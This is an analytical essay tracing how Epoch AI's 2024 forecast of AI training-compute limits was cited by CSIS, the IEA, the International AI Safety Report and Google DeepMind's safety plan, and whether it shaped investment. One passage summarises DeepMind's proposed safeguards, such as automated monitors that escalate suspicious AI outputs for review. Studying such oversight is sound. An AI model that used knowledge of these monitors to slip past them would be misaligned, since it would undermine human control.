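*The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is much closer to Epoch AI's approach. Writing shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, CSIS researchers asked whether money, chips or electricity would stop the growth of generative AI in the United States before 2030. They concluded that electricity was the most serious obstacle.

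CSIS modeled three scenarios, in which the investment boom that began in 2023 lasts two years, five years, or eight or more. In the longest, companies spend a total of $2.35 trillion by 2030. CSIS converted each year's spending into a number of H100-equivalent chips, assuming that the cost per chip falls 48 percent a year, and then calculated how much power the chips would use. By 2030, generative AI would need 84 GW, about as much as the record peak demand on the main Texas grid.

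The conversion to power is inconsistent. CSIS says that it used an efficiency trend of 28 percent a year, but in its figures the power for one H100-equivalent falls from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 in 2030, or 25 percent a year. If 28 percent means that each watt delivers 28 percent more computing speed every year, as in Epoch AI's report, the 2030 figure would be 318 watts. The chips for 2030 would then need about a quarter more power than CSIS calculated.

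CSIS names Epoch AI twice in its text, both times without naming a publication. It first quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, but prefers another institute's faster rate because Epoch AI's figure leaves out improvements in algorithms. It later credits Epoch AI with a projection that TSMC will be able to make 300 to 900 million H100-equivalents by 2030. CSIS expects AI companies to need 159 million, which it concludes would take 15 to 50 percent of TSMC's capacity. The projection may well come from the 2024 report, which examined how much TSMC could produce if it made only AI chips, but this is too uncertain to count as a direct citation.

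CSIS used Epoch AI's work to show that chips would not be the problem, but it based its warning about electricity on its own model. It wanted the government to speed up grid connections, transmission lines, permits and nuclear construction so that the United States could lead in AI.

CSIS compared its result with a 2024 forecast from Berkeley Lab's data-center report for the US Department of Energy. The table lists both alongside the US figures from Epoch AI and the IEA. The 2028 figures for Epoch AI and the IEA assume steady growth between the years before and after.

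| Forecast | What it covers | 2024 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 report | Capacity of all data centers | 40 GW | 70 GW | 90 GW |
| IEA, Base Case | Capacity of all data centers | 42 GW | 75 GW | 100 GW |
| Berkeley Lab, according to CSIS | Demand from all data centers | about 40 GW | 74 to 132 GW | – |
| CSIS, longest boom | Demand from generative AI only | 4 GW | – | 84 GW |

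The IEA's path amounts to growth of about 15.5 percent a year, almost the same as the 15 percent in Epoch AI's report. Both are near the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range for 2028, which supports Epoch AI's view that its figure was conservative. With the IEA's 100 GW, Epoch AI's 2024 method would leave 40 GW for AI after other uses, and about 11 GW for the largest training run instead of 8 GW.

The CSIS scenario would require far more data-center capacity. If generative AI took 84 GW and other computing took the 60 GW that Epoch AI expected, the country would need 144 GW. That is growth of 24 percent a year from 2024, within the range of 10 to 30 percent that Epoch AI considered possible.

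These forecasts share too many sources for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. The IEA's method comes from Berkeley Lab, and the reviewers of the IEA's study included Arman Shehabi of Berkeley Lab and Tom Wilson of EPRI. Epoch AI, the IEA and CSIS all used data from SemiAnalysis.

It is unclear whether Berkeley Lab or RAND, a research organization that has studied AI's power needs, cites the 2024 report. It is also unclear whether the report is cited in reliability assessments by the regional grid operators or by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid.

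### The 2026 update

The IEA published a follow-up in April 2026 and hardly changed its main forecast. It estimated that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. But it considered faster growth before 2030 less likely than it had a year earlier, even though the largest technology companies had invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75 percent more in 2026. The executive summary does not mention Epoch AI.

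The IEA saw shortages at several points in the supply chain and agreed with Epoch AI that high-bandwidth memory would stay scarce through 2027. It added that construction could slow if markets lost confidence, because companies now depended on outside investors. The IEA thought investment in chip factories and power equipment might remove some of these obstacles, and that demand after 2030 could be higher than expected.

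In its report, Epoch AI expected that developers could pay for their own gas plants and have them built in under two years. In 2025, with gas turbines in short supply, the IEA wrote that turbine deliveries for new plants would take several years and might delay some plants beyond 2030. Turbine orders then rose another 70 percent within the year.

Developers are trying this route anyway. The IEA expects gas plants at data centers to provide 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, although only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. To supply a data center reliably, a developer has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs. This would raise Epoch AI's price for a gas plant without carbon capture from $900 to between $1,170 and $1,530 per kilowatt of demand. The chips that use a kilowatt cost more than ten times as much,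 so Epoch AI was right that developers could afford the plants, but too optimistic about how soon they could get them.

Ordinary grid connections face delays too. In its 2025 study, the IEA estimated that about 20 percent of the data-center capacity it expected by 2030 was at risk of delay. If the same share of the 58 GW it expected the United States to add were delayed, the country would have 88 GW in 2030, slightly less than Epoch AI assumed.

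### Do the forecasts run too high?

Critics such as the energy analyst Amory Lovins argue that forecasts of AI's electricity demand are exaggerated, and Morgan Stanley's investment-management arm has recalled failed forecasts from 1999. The IEA's history of data centers lends this view some support. US data centers almost doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, and people worried that it would keep growing out of control. Over the next ten years, internet traffic grew by more than 25 percent a year, but the electricity use of the world's data centers grew by only 3 percent. Companies moved computing from small server rooms to large, efficient data centers, and engineers built servers that wasted less power while idle.

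AI could follow the same path. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. It also notes that not all planned data centers will open, and that developers often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Investors took the possibility seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek's efficient model appeared and shares of important energy companies fell by about 20 percent in a week.

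However, data centers have already made many of the efficiency gains that held down demand before 2015. Company-run server rooms fell from 85 percent of data-center capacity in 2005 to 28 percent now, so replacing them now saves less energy. AI servers already spend little time idle. People also use AI for harder work as it gets cheaper, and generating video or carrying out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

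Growth in 2025 also counts against the critics. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity than in 2024, and those that specialize in AI used 50 percent more. The Base Case requires average growth of a little under 15 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. For consumption to reach only the Headwinds figure of 669 TWh in 2030, growth would now have to fall below 7 percent a year. However, few governments require data centers to report their electricity use, and the IEA describes all global figures for past years as modeled estimates. When it finds that 2025 matched its projection, it is partly comparing one of its models with another. One year of fast growth also can't rule out a slowdown like the one after 2005.

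If the critics are right because chips become more efficient, a run of 2e29 FLOP would be easier, since each gigawatt would provide more computation. If they are right because demand for AI is weak, developers would have less reason to train such a model, but they would also face less competition for power. Epoch AI asked only whether the run was feasible, so neither possibility contradicts its conclusion.

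The criticism does affect the calculation behind that conclusion, because Epoch AI used forecasts of demand to estimate supply. In the IEA's Headwinds case, the world has 30 percent less data-center capacity in 2030 than in the Base Case. The same reduction would leave the United States with about 70 GW. What remains for the largest training run depends on who gives up the missing 30 GW:

AI gives up all of it: (70 − 60) × 33% × 80% ≈ 3 GW

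AI and other uses each lose 30 percent: (70 − 42) × 33% × 80% ≈ 7 GW

A developer with 7 GW could still complete the headline training run in seven months, while one with 3 GW could complete only about half of it in that time. 3 GW is the limit if utilities and turbine makers cannot deliver more. But if the capacity is missing because few customers ordered it, a developer who ordered early enough could still have more built.

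## AI developers and safety researchers

Estimates of how large training runs might get are useful to AI safety researchers because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and safeguards take time to develop. In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind cited Epoch AI's August 2024 report as a premise for their safety plan. They reasoned that if training runs can keep growing until 2030, safety work has to be ready for the resulting models.

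### From feasible scaling to a safety plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from severely harming humanity. By AGI they mean a system at least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that someone will build one by 2030. Part of their reasoning goes as follows:

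1. AI has improved mainly because developers used more compute, more data and better algorithms.
2. All three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for another five years.
3. This growth will keep making AI more capable.
4. Safety researchers should therefore prepare for much more capable systems built with today's methods, possibly within a few years.

The August 2024 report supports the second step, and Shah and colleagues call it the most detailed study of the question so far. They go through power, chips, data and latency in turn and report that none of them should prevent a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030. For algorithms they rely on a different study, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If both trends last five years, they multiply:

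More compute: 4⁵ ≈ 1,000

Better algorithms: 2^(60 ÷ 8) ≈ 180

Combined: 1,000 × 180 = 180,000

A model in 2030 could then perform like one trained with 2025 methods and 180,000 times the compute. By this calculation, which Shah and colleagues do not make, much of their premise depends on factors outside Epoch AI's four limits.

They are less sure of the third step than of the first two. Language models' prediction errors have fallen smoothly as compute grew across six orders of magnitude, so they would be surprised if more compute stopped helping, but accept that it might.

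Shah and colleagues keep Epoch AI's caveat about money, writing that technical feasibility is no evidence that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. They expect the decision to depend on whether intermediate models create enough economic value, and think the incentive to automate work is very large because pay for labor makes up more than half of the world's output. They accurately report that Epoch AI found the investment plausible, but omit that it considered a thorough analysis of the question beyond its scope. They mention the uncertainty about chips but not the 80% intervals or the finding that power would probably be the first limit.

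Shah and colleagues misstate the power limit in their summary. They describe the necessary power as campuses of 1 to 5 GW, but that is how much Epoch AI thought a single campus could get. The headline training run would need about 6 GW. They also present distributed training as a way to get even more power, although Epoch AI's conclusion largely depended on it.

The mistake does little harm to their plan, because the plan only requires continued scaling to be plausible. If progress slows sharply, some of their research will lose its relevance, but so will the dangers it was meant to prevent. A utility that built a power plant for the same growth would still have to pay for the plant if that growth never came. Preparing too late would be much worse for safety researchers, so Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, with measures that a developer could quickly add to its current methods.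 For example, they would use AI systems to help people judge other systems' work, and have cheap automated monitors pass the most suspicious cases on for closer review. They leave out theoretical research that might take many years to become useful.

The plan depends more heavily on another assumption, that AI will not suddenly become much more capable if compute and research effort grow gradually. This assumption lets the researchers prepare for the next few increases in scale and postpone work on more distant dangers. But compute for a single model may not grow gradually. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has enough hardware for a training run 20 times the size of Grok 4's, an increase that would take more than two years at fourfold annual growth.

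If a new way of building AI replaced the current one, Shah and colleagues would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They think this is unlikely to happen soon because developers have invested so much money and training in current methods, but they acknowledge that rising costs give developers a reason to look for cheaper alternatives.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments received a similar premise through the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts help to prepare. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), first published in May 2024, three months before Epoch AI's report, warned that chip production "may limit" the growth of compute. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that the difficulties with chips "can likely be overcome", and cited Epoch AI's report in support.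 Other developments may have contributed to the change, but the new edition relies on Epoch AI for the two main figures in that passage: the share of the world's AI chips that a single company could own, and the size of the training run that chip production would allow.

The table compares Epoch AI's figures with those in the January 2025 edition and its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

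| | Epoch AI, August 2024 | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | Fourfold | Fourfold | Fivefold |
| Size of runs in 2030 if the trend continues | 10,000 times GPT-4 | 10,000 times GPT-4 | 3,000 times current models |
| Size that the limits would allow | 10,000 times GPT-4 (power) | 100,000 times GPT-4 (chips) | 125 times current models |
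| Power for the largest run | 6 GW | 1 to 5 GW | 4 to 16 GW |

The figure of 100,000 comes from Epoch AI's estimate for chips alone. The median was 9e29 FLOP:

9e29 ÷ 2e25 = 45,000 times GPT-4

The experts probably rounded this to the nearest power of ten. They seem to have done the same when they expected runs of "roughly 100x" GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026, since three years of fourfold growth gives 64. (They may instead have used Epoch AI's extreme case, in which TSMC makes only AI chips. That would allow 50,000 to a million times GPT-4's compute.)

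Epoch AI's headline figure of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute reflects the power limit as well as the trend. A run of 100,000 times GPT-4's compute would need about 60 GW for seven months, while Epoch AI thought that one developer could get 45 GW at most. The 10,000 and 100,000 figures are compatible, but Epoch AI considered only the smaller run likely to be feasible. The January 2025 edition correctly uses the larger figure to show that chip production leaves room for the trend to continue. Quoting that figure alone as the scale possible in 2030 overstates Epoch AI's conclusion tenfold.

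The edition is less careful about power. It puts the largest run's need at 1 to 5 GW, much as Shah and colleagues and The Decoder did. The range in the 2026 edition is a forecast of need and matches the one in Epoch AI's joint study with EPRI.

The 2026 edition has a problem of its own. Its summary expects that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. The text that follows says that compute could keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chips or energy, and that the current rate would bring a 3,000-fold increase. Measured from Grok 4, the largest known run, the two figures lead to very different models:

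5e26 × 125 ≈ 6e28 FLOP

5e26 × 3,000 = 1.5e30 FLOP

The first is about a third the size of Epoch AI's headline training run, and the second is more than seven times as large. A government preparing for the models of 2030 would need to know which of the two to expect.

Both editions keep the main reservations. In January 2025 the experts wrote that it was unclear how much more capable the larger models would be, or whether they would earn enough to justify their cost. They also thought the pace would probably become unsustainable after the 2020s. The 2026 edition puts the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost $1 to $10 billion. It also warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if revenue disappoints.

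The 2026 edition also gives governments four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. Estimates of how far compute can grow support the third, in which AI systems do professional work that would take a person a month. But the experts consider all four plausible and disagree on which is most likely. They see feasible scaling as a reason to prepare for rapid progress without ruling out a plateau.

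*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) applies the same premise to a more speculative question, how much computing power might be available for digital minds. It relies on "Epoch's estimates of training runs" for the premise that compute trends could continue until 2030. That phrase fits the August 2024 report but could refer to other Epoch AI work, so it does not count as a direct citation.

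### A successor that expects growth

Five months after its researchers published their safety plan, Google DeepMind became the sponsor of Epoch AI's next long forecast, *AI in 2030*. According to the title page, Google DeepMind commissioned the report and the views are the authors' own. Epoch AI again examined data, chips and power, and found no obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. In the 2024 report, it had estimated how large a training run each limit would allow. This time it started by assuming continued growth and looked for reasons it might stop. The most credible were a change in investors' mood or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of AI research, though this could also speed progress up.

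Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1e29 FLOP, which it described as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. That ratio implies a 2025 baseline of about 1e26 FLOP, but the increase from Grok 4 would be only 200-fold. The largest runs would need about 10 GW of power, and Epoch AI acknowledged that developers might be unable to arrange more than a few gigawatts by 2030.

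Epoch AI wrote in its conclusion that the largest models "will cost hundreds of billions of dollars", but this is the price of the hardware. A developer can use the same chips to build several models and to serve customers, so Epoch AI put the cost of developing each model in the billions. It thought the hardware could pay for itself if AI made enough workers more productive. In its more optimistic calculation, AI doubles output on half of all tasks that people can do remotely, which raises GDP by 7 to 10 percent.

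About half of the new report is about what AI will do for research, which the 2024 report hardly covered. Epoch AI was almost certain that scientists would get AI assistants as useful as those programmers already had, and expected them to raise productivity by at least 10 to 20 percent in work that needs no experiments. The estimate comes from trials with programmers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. In biology, Epoch AI expected better predictions of how molecules interact, but few new medicines by 2030, because any drug approved by then would already be in development.

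Epoch AI thought that AI might solve difficult mathematics tests such as FrontierMath as early as 2027. Mathematicians predicted that a system able to do this could help them sketch arguments, find relevant results and turn proofs into a form that computers can check. But Epoch AI was unsure how well the tests predict whether a system would be useful in these ways, because they resemble mathematicians' daily work less than programming tests resemble programmers' daily work.

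*AI in 2030* is more confident and more urgent than the 2024 report. Epoch AI predicted that AI would be at least as important as the internet by 2030 and wrote, "We must prepare for that world now." But it said in the conclusion that it had "not examined the risks". It mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous agents and lost jobs in a single paragraph, and took no position on how governments should regulate AI. Shah and colleagues had started from much the same forecast and devoted their whole paper to preventing harm.

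### Planning for safety and planning for growth

A developer can use the forecast in Epoch AI's August 2024 report to plan both safety work and new data centers. Safety planning only requires that much larger models be plausible. To decide how much to build, a company also needs to know how likely those models are, when they will arrive and what customers will pay, and the report contains little about this. The report would be more useful for deciding which resources to secure first. A company that took the limits it describes seriously would apply for grid connections and reserve chip packaging and memory years ahead, before its rivals did.

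Google DeepMind's commissioning of *AI in 2030* is the most suggestive public evidence that a developer wanted Epoch AI's forecasts for more than safety. The report has chapters on investment, hardware and energy, which would interest someone planning data centers. But Google DeepMind also does scientific research, the subject of the report's second half, and could have wanted the forecast for that or for discussions with governments. The report also came out too late to influence companies' existing spending plans, which Epoch AI argued were already large enough to keep compute growing until 2028.

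The safety paper is weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues write that AI developers have invested heavily on the assumption that current methods will keep working, and that these commitments are expensive to change. They cite the rising cost of training and Nvidia's growth, but do not describe how Google decides what to build. They also treat whether companies will be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars as a forecasting question, although Google is one of the few companies that will decide this.

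## Whether the report changed investment or planning decisions

No investor, executive or utility is known to have publicly credited Epoch AI's August 2024 report with changing a decision to build or spend. The report did change what some advisers to governments wrote. Citations alone can't show whether it affected a decision, because a company can cite the report to justify a data center it had already decided to build, and an executive can act on the report without mentioning it.

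### What would count as an effect

The simplest evidence would be a decision-maker citing the report as a reason for a decision. Better evidence would be a plan written before the report came out on 20 August 2024 and revised afterwards, with a change that follows from Epoch AI's findings. A figure in a plan can also be traced to the report, but only if nobody else had published it. For example, a planner who allowed 8 GW for one developer's largest training run probably got the figure from Epoch AI.

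Most of the report's numbers cannot be used to trace its influence on investment or planning decisions. For example, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the federal government create "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 GW. Epoch AI's upper limit for a single campus is also 5 GW, but that figure had already appeared in the press, so the match does not establish that the proposal drew on the report.

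A figure credited to Epoch AI may come from work other than its August 2024 report. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's research memo, credits "Epoch AI" with a figure of about 30 GW for AI data centers worldwide. The August 2024 report also contains a figure of 30 GW, but for American AI capacity in 2030, so the memo almost certainly used Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025.

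The International AI Safety Report comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because its experts became more optimistic about chip production between two editions and cited Epoch AI's report for the figures. This change of view is documented, but in an assessment that governments read, not in a budget. Google DeepMind's safety researchers also relied on Epoch AI's report, but their plan would probably have been much the same without it. Activant Capital used the report's figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in a market forecast, but that doesn't show whether the report changed its investments.

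### The order of events

| Date | Event | Could the report have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Amazon's 960 MW nuclear contract is public, and the press reports a $100 billion plan for Stargate | No |
| May 2024 | Goldman Sachs and EPRI publish their forecasts | No |
| June 2024 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on AI's electricity needs | No |
| 20 August 2024 | Epoch AI publishes the report | – |
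| 12 September 2024 | The White House meets technology and power companies | Barely |
| January 2025 | President Biden signs an order on AI infrastructure, and OpenAI announces the $500 billion Stargate program | Possibly |
| 2025 | Four technology companies invest about $410 billion | Possibly |
| 2026 | The same four plan to invest about $725 billion | Possibly |

(The 2026 figure comes from Tomales Bay Capital, which puts the increase over 2025 at 77 percent. The 2025 figure follows from that.)

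The report cannot have started the investment boom, because it drew on evidence that the boom was already under way. Epoch AI cited Amazon's contract, the Stargate plan and both May forecasts, and wrote that Stargate suggested major technology companies were already preparing for the scales the report considered. It also cited reports that Meta wanted the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and that Microsoft planned to triple its stock of AI chips to 1.8 million by December.

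Congress had also taken up the subject. For its June hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce collected a letter from the gas pipeline company Williams and a news article on how AI's electricity demand might delay the closing of coal plants. Six days later, the Institute for Progress, the think tank that proposed the 5 GW zones, launched *Compute in America* (2024), a series on building AI data centers in the United States.

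Given the order of events, the report could have made the boom larger or longer, but to show that it did, we would need to know what companies would have spent without it. Spending was already rising fast. According to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), issued with the January order, private spending on data-center construction in the United States had doubled in two years, adjusted for inflation, or grown about 41 percent a year. The four companies' 77 percent increase in 2026 is steeper, though it covers all their investment worldwide. Customer demand is a more direct explanation for the spending. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the cloud business's AI revenue was already in the billions and growing by more than 100 percent a year.

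Construction times also limit how much the report could have changed so far. If a data center took two years to build and opened before late August 2026, its owner had decided to build it before the report came out.

### A test case in Washington

The January 2025 order is the best place to look for an effect on public planning, because the dates fit and the White House listed its sources. It directed the government to choose federal land for AI data centers and speed up their permits. The first public step toward the order came on 12 September 2024, just over three weeks after Epoch AI's report, when officials met cloud companies, AI developers and utilities. They then set up a task force on data centers. Officials could have read the report by then, but they are unlikely to have arranged the meeting because of it.

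The White House took its forecasts of electricity demand from Goldman Sachs, EPRI, Wells Fargo and the Department of Energy. It cited Epoch AI's researchers only once, for a different paper, which found that the cost of training leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Ben Cottier, the paper's lead author, also co-wrote the August report. But the White House used the paper to argue that high costs could keep new companies out of the market, a point unrelated to power. The assessment also mentions, as Epoch AI's report did, that developers had begun to train some large models at several sites, but Google had already disclosed this about its Gemini model.

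Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, may be a personal link between the report and the order. Epoch AI thanks him in the report's acknowledgments. ChinaTalk's *Energy* is an interview with Fist, his colleague Arnab Datta and Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the order as a member of Biden's National Security Council staff. But Fist's institute was working on the subject ten weeks before the report appeared, and he could have made the same case without it.

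### Forecasts that returned to their authors

Epoch AI took its growth rate for American data centers from utilities, Goldman Sachs and EPRI, and assumed that the power supply would not outgrow their forecasts. The report therefore cannot serve as a check on those forecasts, because its power limit would have been lower if the forecasters had expected slower growth. Utilities, banks and EPRI's members could still read its conclusion as confirmation that they were right.

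The word "independent" makes Epoch AI's reliance on industry data easy to miss. On its press page, Epoch AI calls itself an "independent research nonprofit", a claim about its interests that can be true even when its data come from the industry. In the report, it also called Goldman Sachs's and EPRI's growth rates "other independent estimates" that agreed with the utilities' rates, although both organizations may have drawn on the utilities' own plans.

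Epoch AI's report used press coverage of Stargate as evidence that a 5 GW campus might be possible and that companies might pay for training runs on this scale. If a Microsoft executive had taken the report as outside support for building Stargate, part of that support would have come from Microsoft's own plan.

The report's estimate that American data centers could reach 90 GW by 2030 mostly repeated the power industry's own forecasts, so it offered utilities little new information. But Epoch AI also calculated that this much power would be enough for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and that latency would not prevent one. Goldman Sachs and Dominion had not done this work, so a reader who already knew the power forecasts could still learn from the report.

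Some of the report's likeliest readers had already heard or even shaped its arguments before publication. The acknowledgments thank Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, whose firm supplied the starting figures for data-center capacity. (He is not the Patel who co-wrote *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.) They also thank Andy Lubershane, who was a partner and head of research at Energy Impact Partners, a venture firm that invests in climate technology, according to Latitude Media's *Four technologies for surviving the ‘electricity gauntlet’ for utilities*. Epoch AI does not specify what either man contributed.

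Lubershane was already concerned about power shortages before the report came out. In the spring of 2024, he said he had been warning for a year of an "electricity gauntlet", in which demand from data centers, factories and electric cars grows while new supply stalls. By then, he thought, almost everyone in the power industry agreed. He expected North America to need a lot more gas power, which Epoch AI also suggested for developers in a hurry.

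Policy researchers drew on the same few sources. McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), writing for CSIS, cite Goldman Sachs and McKinsey and call SemiAnalysis's tracking the best in the industry. Their paper, the White House assessment and Epoch AI's report agree on fast growth, and all three use Goldman Sachs as a source. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) observes that influential consulting and investment firms had amplified worries about AI's power use.

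Epoch AI correctly used Goldman Sachs's forecast of 400 TWh in 2030 for all American data centers, an average of about 46 GW. The White House published the same figure but described it in a note as covering AI alone. By Goldman Sachs's figures, as Epoch AI reported them, other computing would account for 304 TWh, so the note overstates AI's share about fourfold.

### What Epoch AI and its users have said

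Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* makes the strongest claim of influence, saying the August report was "already helping governments plan for the infrastructure needed for AI development," but it names no government or plan. Epoch AI was trying to raise up to $10 million at the time, which gave it a reason to describe its influence generously. Epoch AI also counted 1.5 million views on Twitter, which measure attention, and a discussion of the report by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress but doesn't plan infrastructure. That discussion appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, a December 2024 overview of how AI might affect growth, jobs and the federal budget.

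Some people who control large budgets have used Epoch AI's other work. Epoch AI says that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google have cited data from its databases, which are separate from the report. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub who invests in AI companies, called Epoch AI his "go-to resource for field-wide trends." Because the institute could reach such people, it is more plausible that the report affected decisions without anyone recording it.

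A year later, Epoch AI (2026) published ten replies to a survey of how its work had helped people. None mentions the August 2024 report, and none comes from a bank, utility, chip maker or data-center company. The survey asked only about the past year, so respondents had little reason to bring up older work. Two of the replies show what specific evidence looks like:

- Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that Epoch AI's reports often supplied numbers for an analysis of AI timelines, which informs the foundation's grants. This is a real link to decisions about money, although the foundation is also Epoch AI's largest donor.
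- Philip Fox of the KIRA Center wrote that a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of AI clusters, and had informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

Epoch AI also took part in the British government's first AI Energy Council and briefed members of Congress. These meetings gave it a chance to influence planning, but there is no record that any plan changed as a result.

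### Who could have learned something from it

The report may have influenced decisions by people who couldn't have done the calculation themselves. Before August 2024, someone who wanted to know whether AI could keep scaling had to combine a utility's load forecast, TSMC's packaging plans, an estimate of the size of the web and a formula for delays between chips. Epoch AI combined them into a single answer, and a legislator or fund manager could repeat "10,000 times GPT-4" without understanding any of the parts. It also helped that people with opposing views trusted Epoch AI. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote in the survey that all camps in Washington do, because they don't suspect it of deciding its conclusions in advance.

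The report is unlikely to have persuaded the companies that buy most of the chips and power to build more, because they had better information of their own. Epoch AI could only estimate Google's stock of chips to within a factor of three or four, but Google knew how many it had. Dominion knew the terms of its 5.8 GW of contracts with data centers. The White House wrote that leading developers' internal forecasts of power use were higher than the public ones.

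Companies' private data also have gaps. Google lacks Microsoft's data on its chips, for example, and a developer planning for 2030 has to guess how much of the world's chip packaging and memory its rivals will take. A public estimate of the total could help, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year can also buy research from firms such as SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI relied on too.

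Large companies may have more use for public estimates when they need to persuade others. In July 2025, Anthropic published a proposal for how the US government could speed up construction of data centers and power plants. Anthropic based its claim that models keep improving with more compute and energy on public data as well as its own research. Officials can't inspect a company's internal research, so it helps to point to published work.

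The report probably led to some spending on further research. Within 13 months of its publication, Epoch AI had completed *AI in 2030* for Google DeepMind and a joint study with EPRI. Both projects closely continued the report's work, so it probably helped Epoch AI win them, although this is an inference from their subjects and dates.
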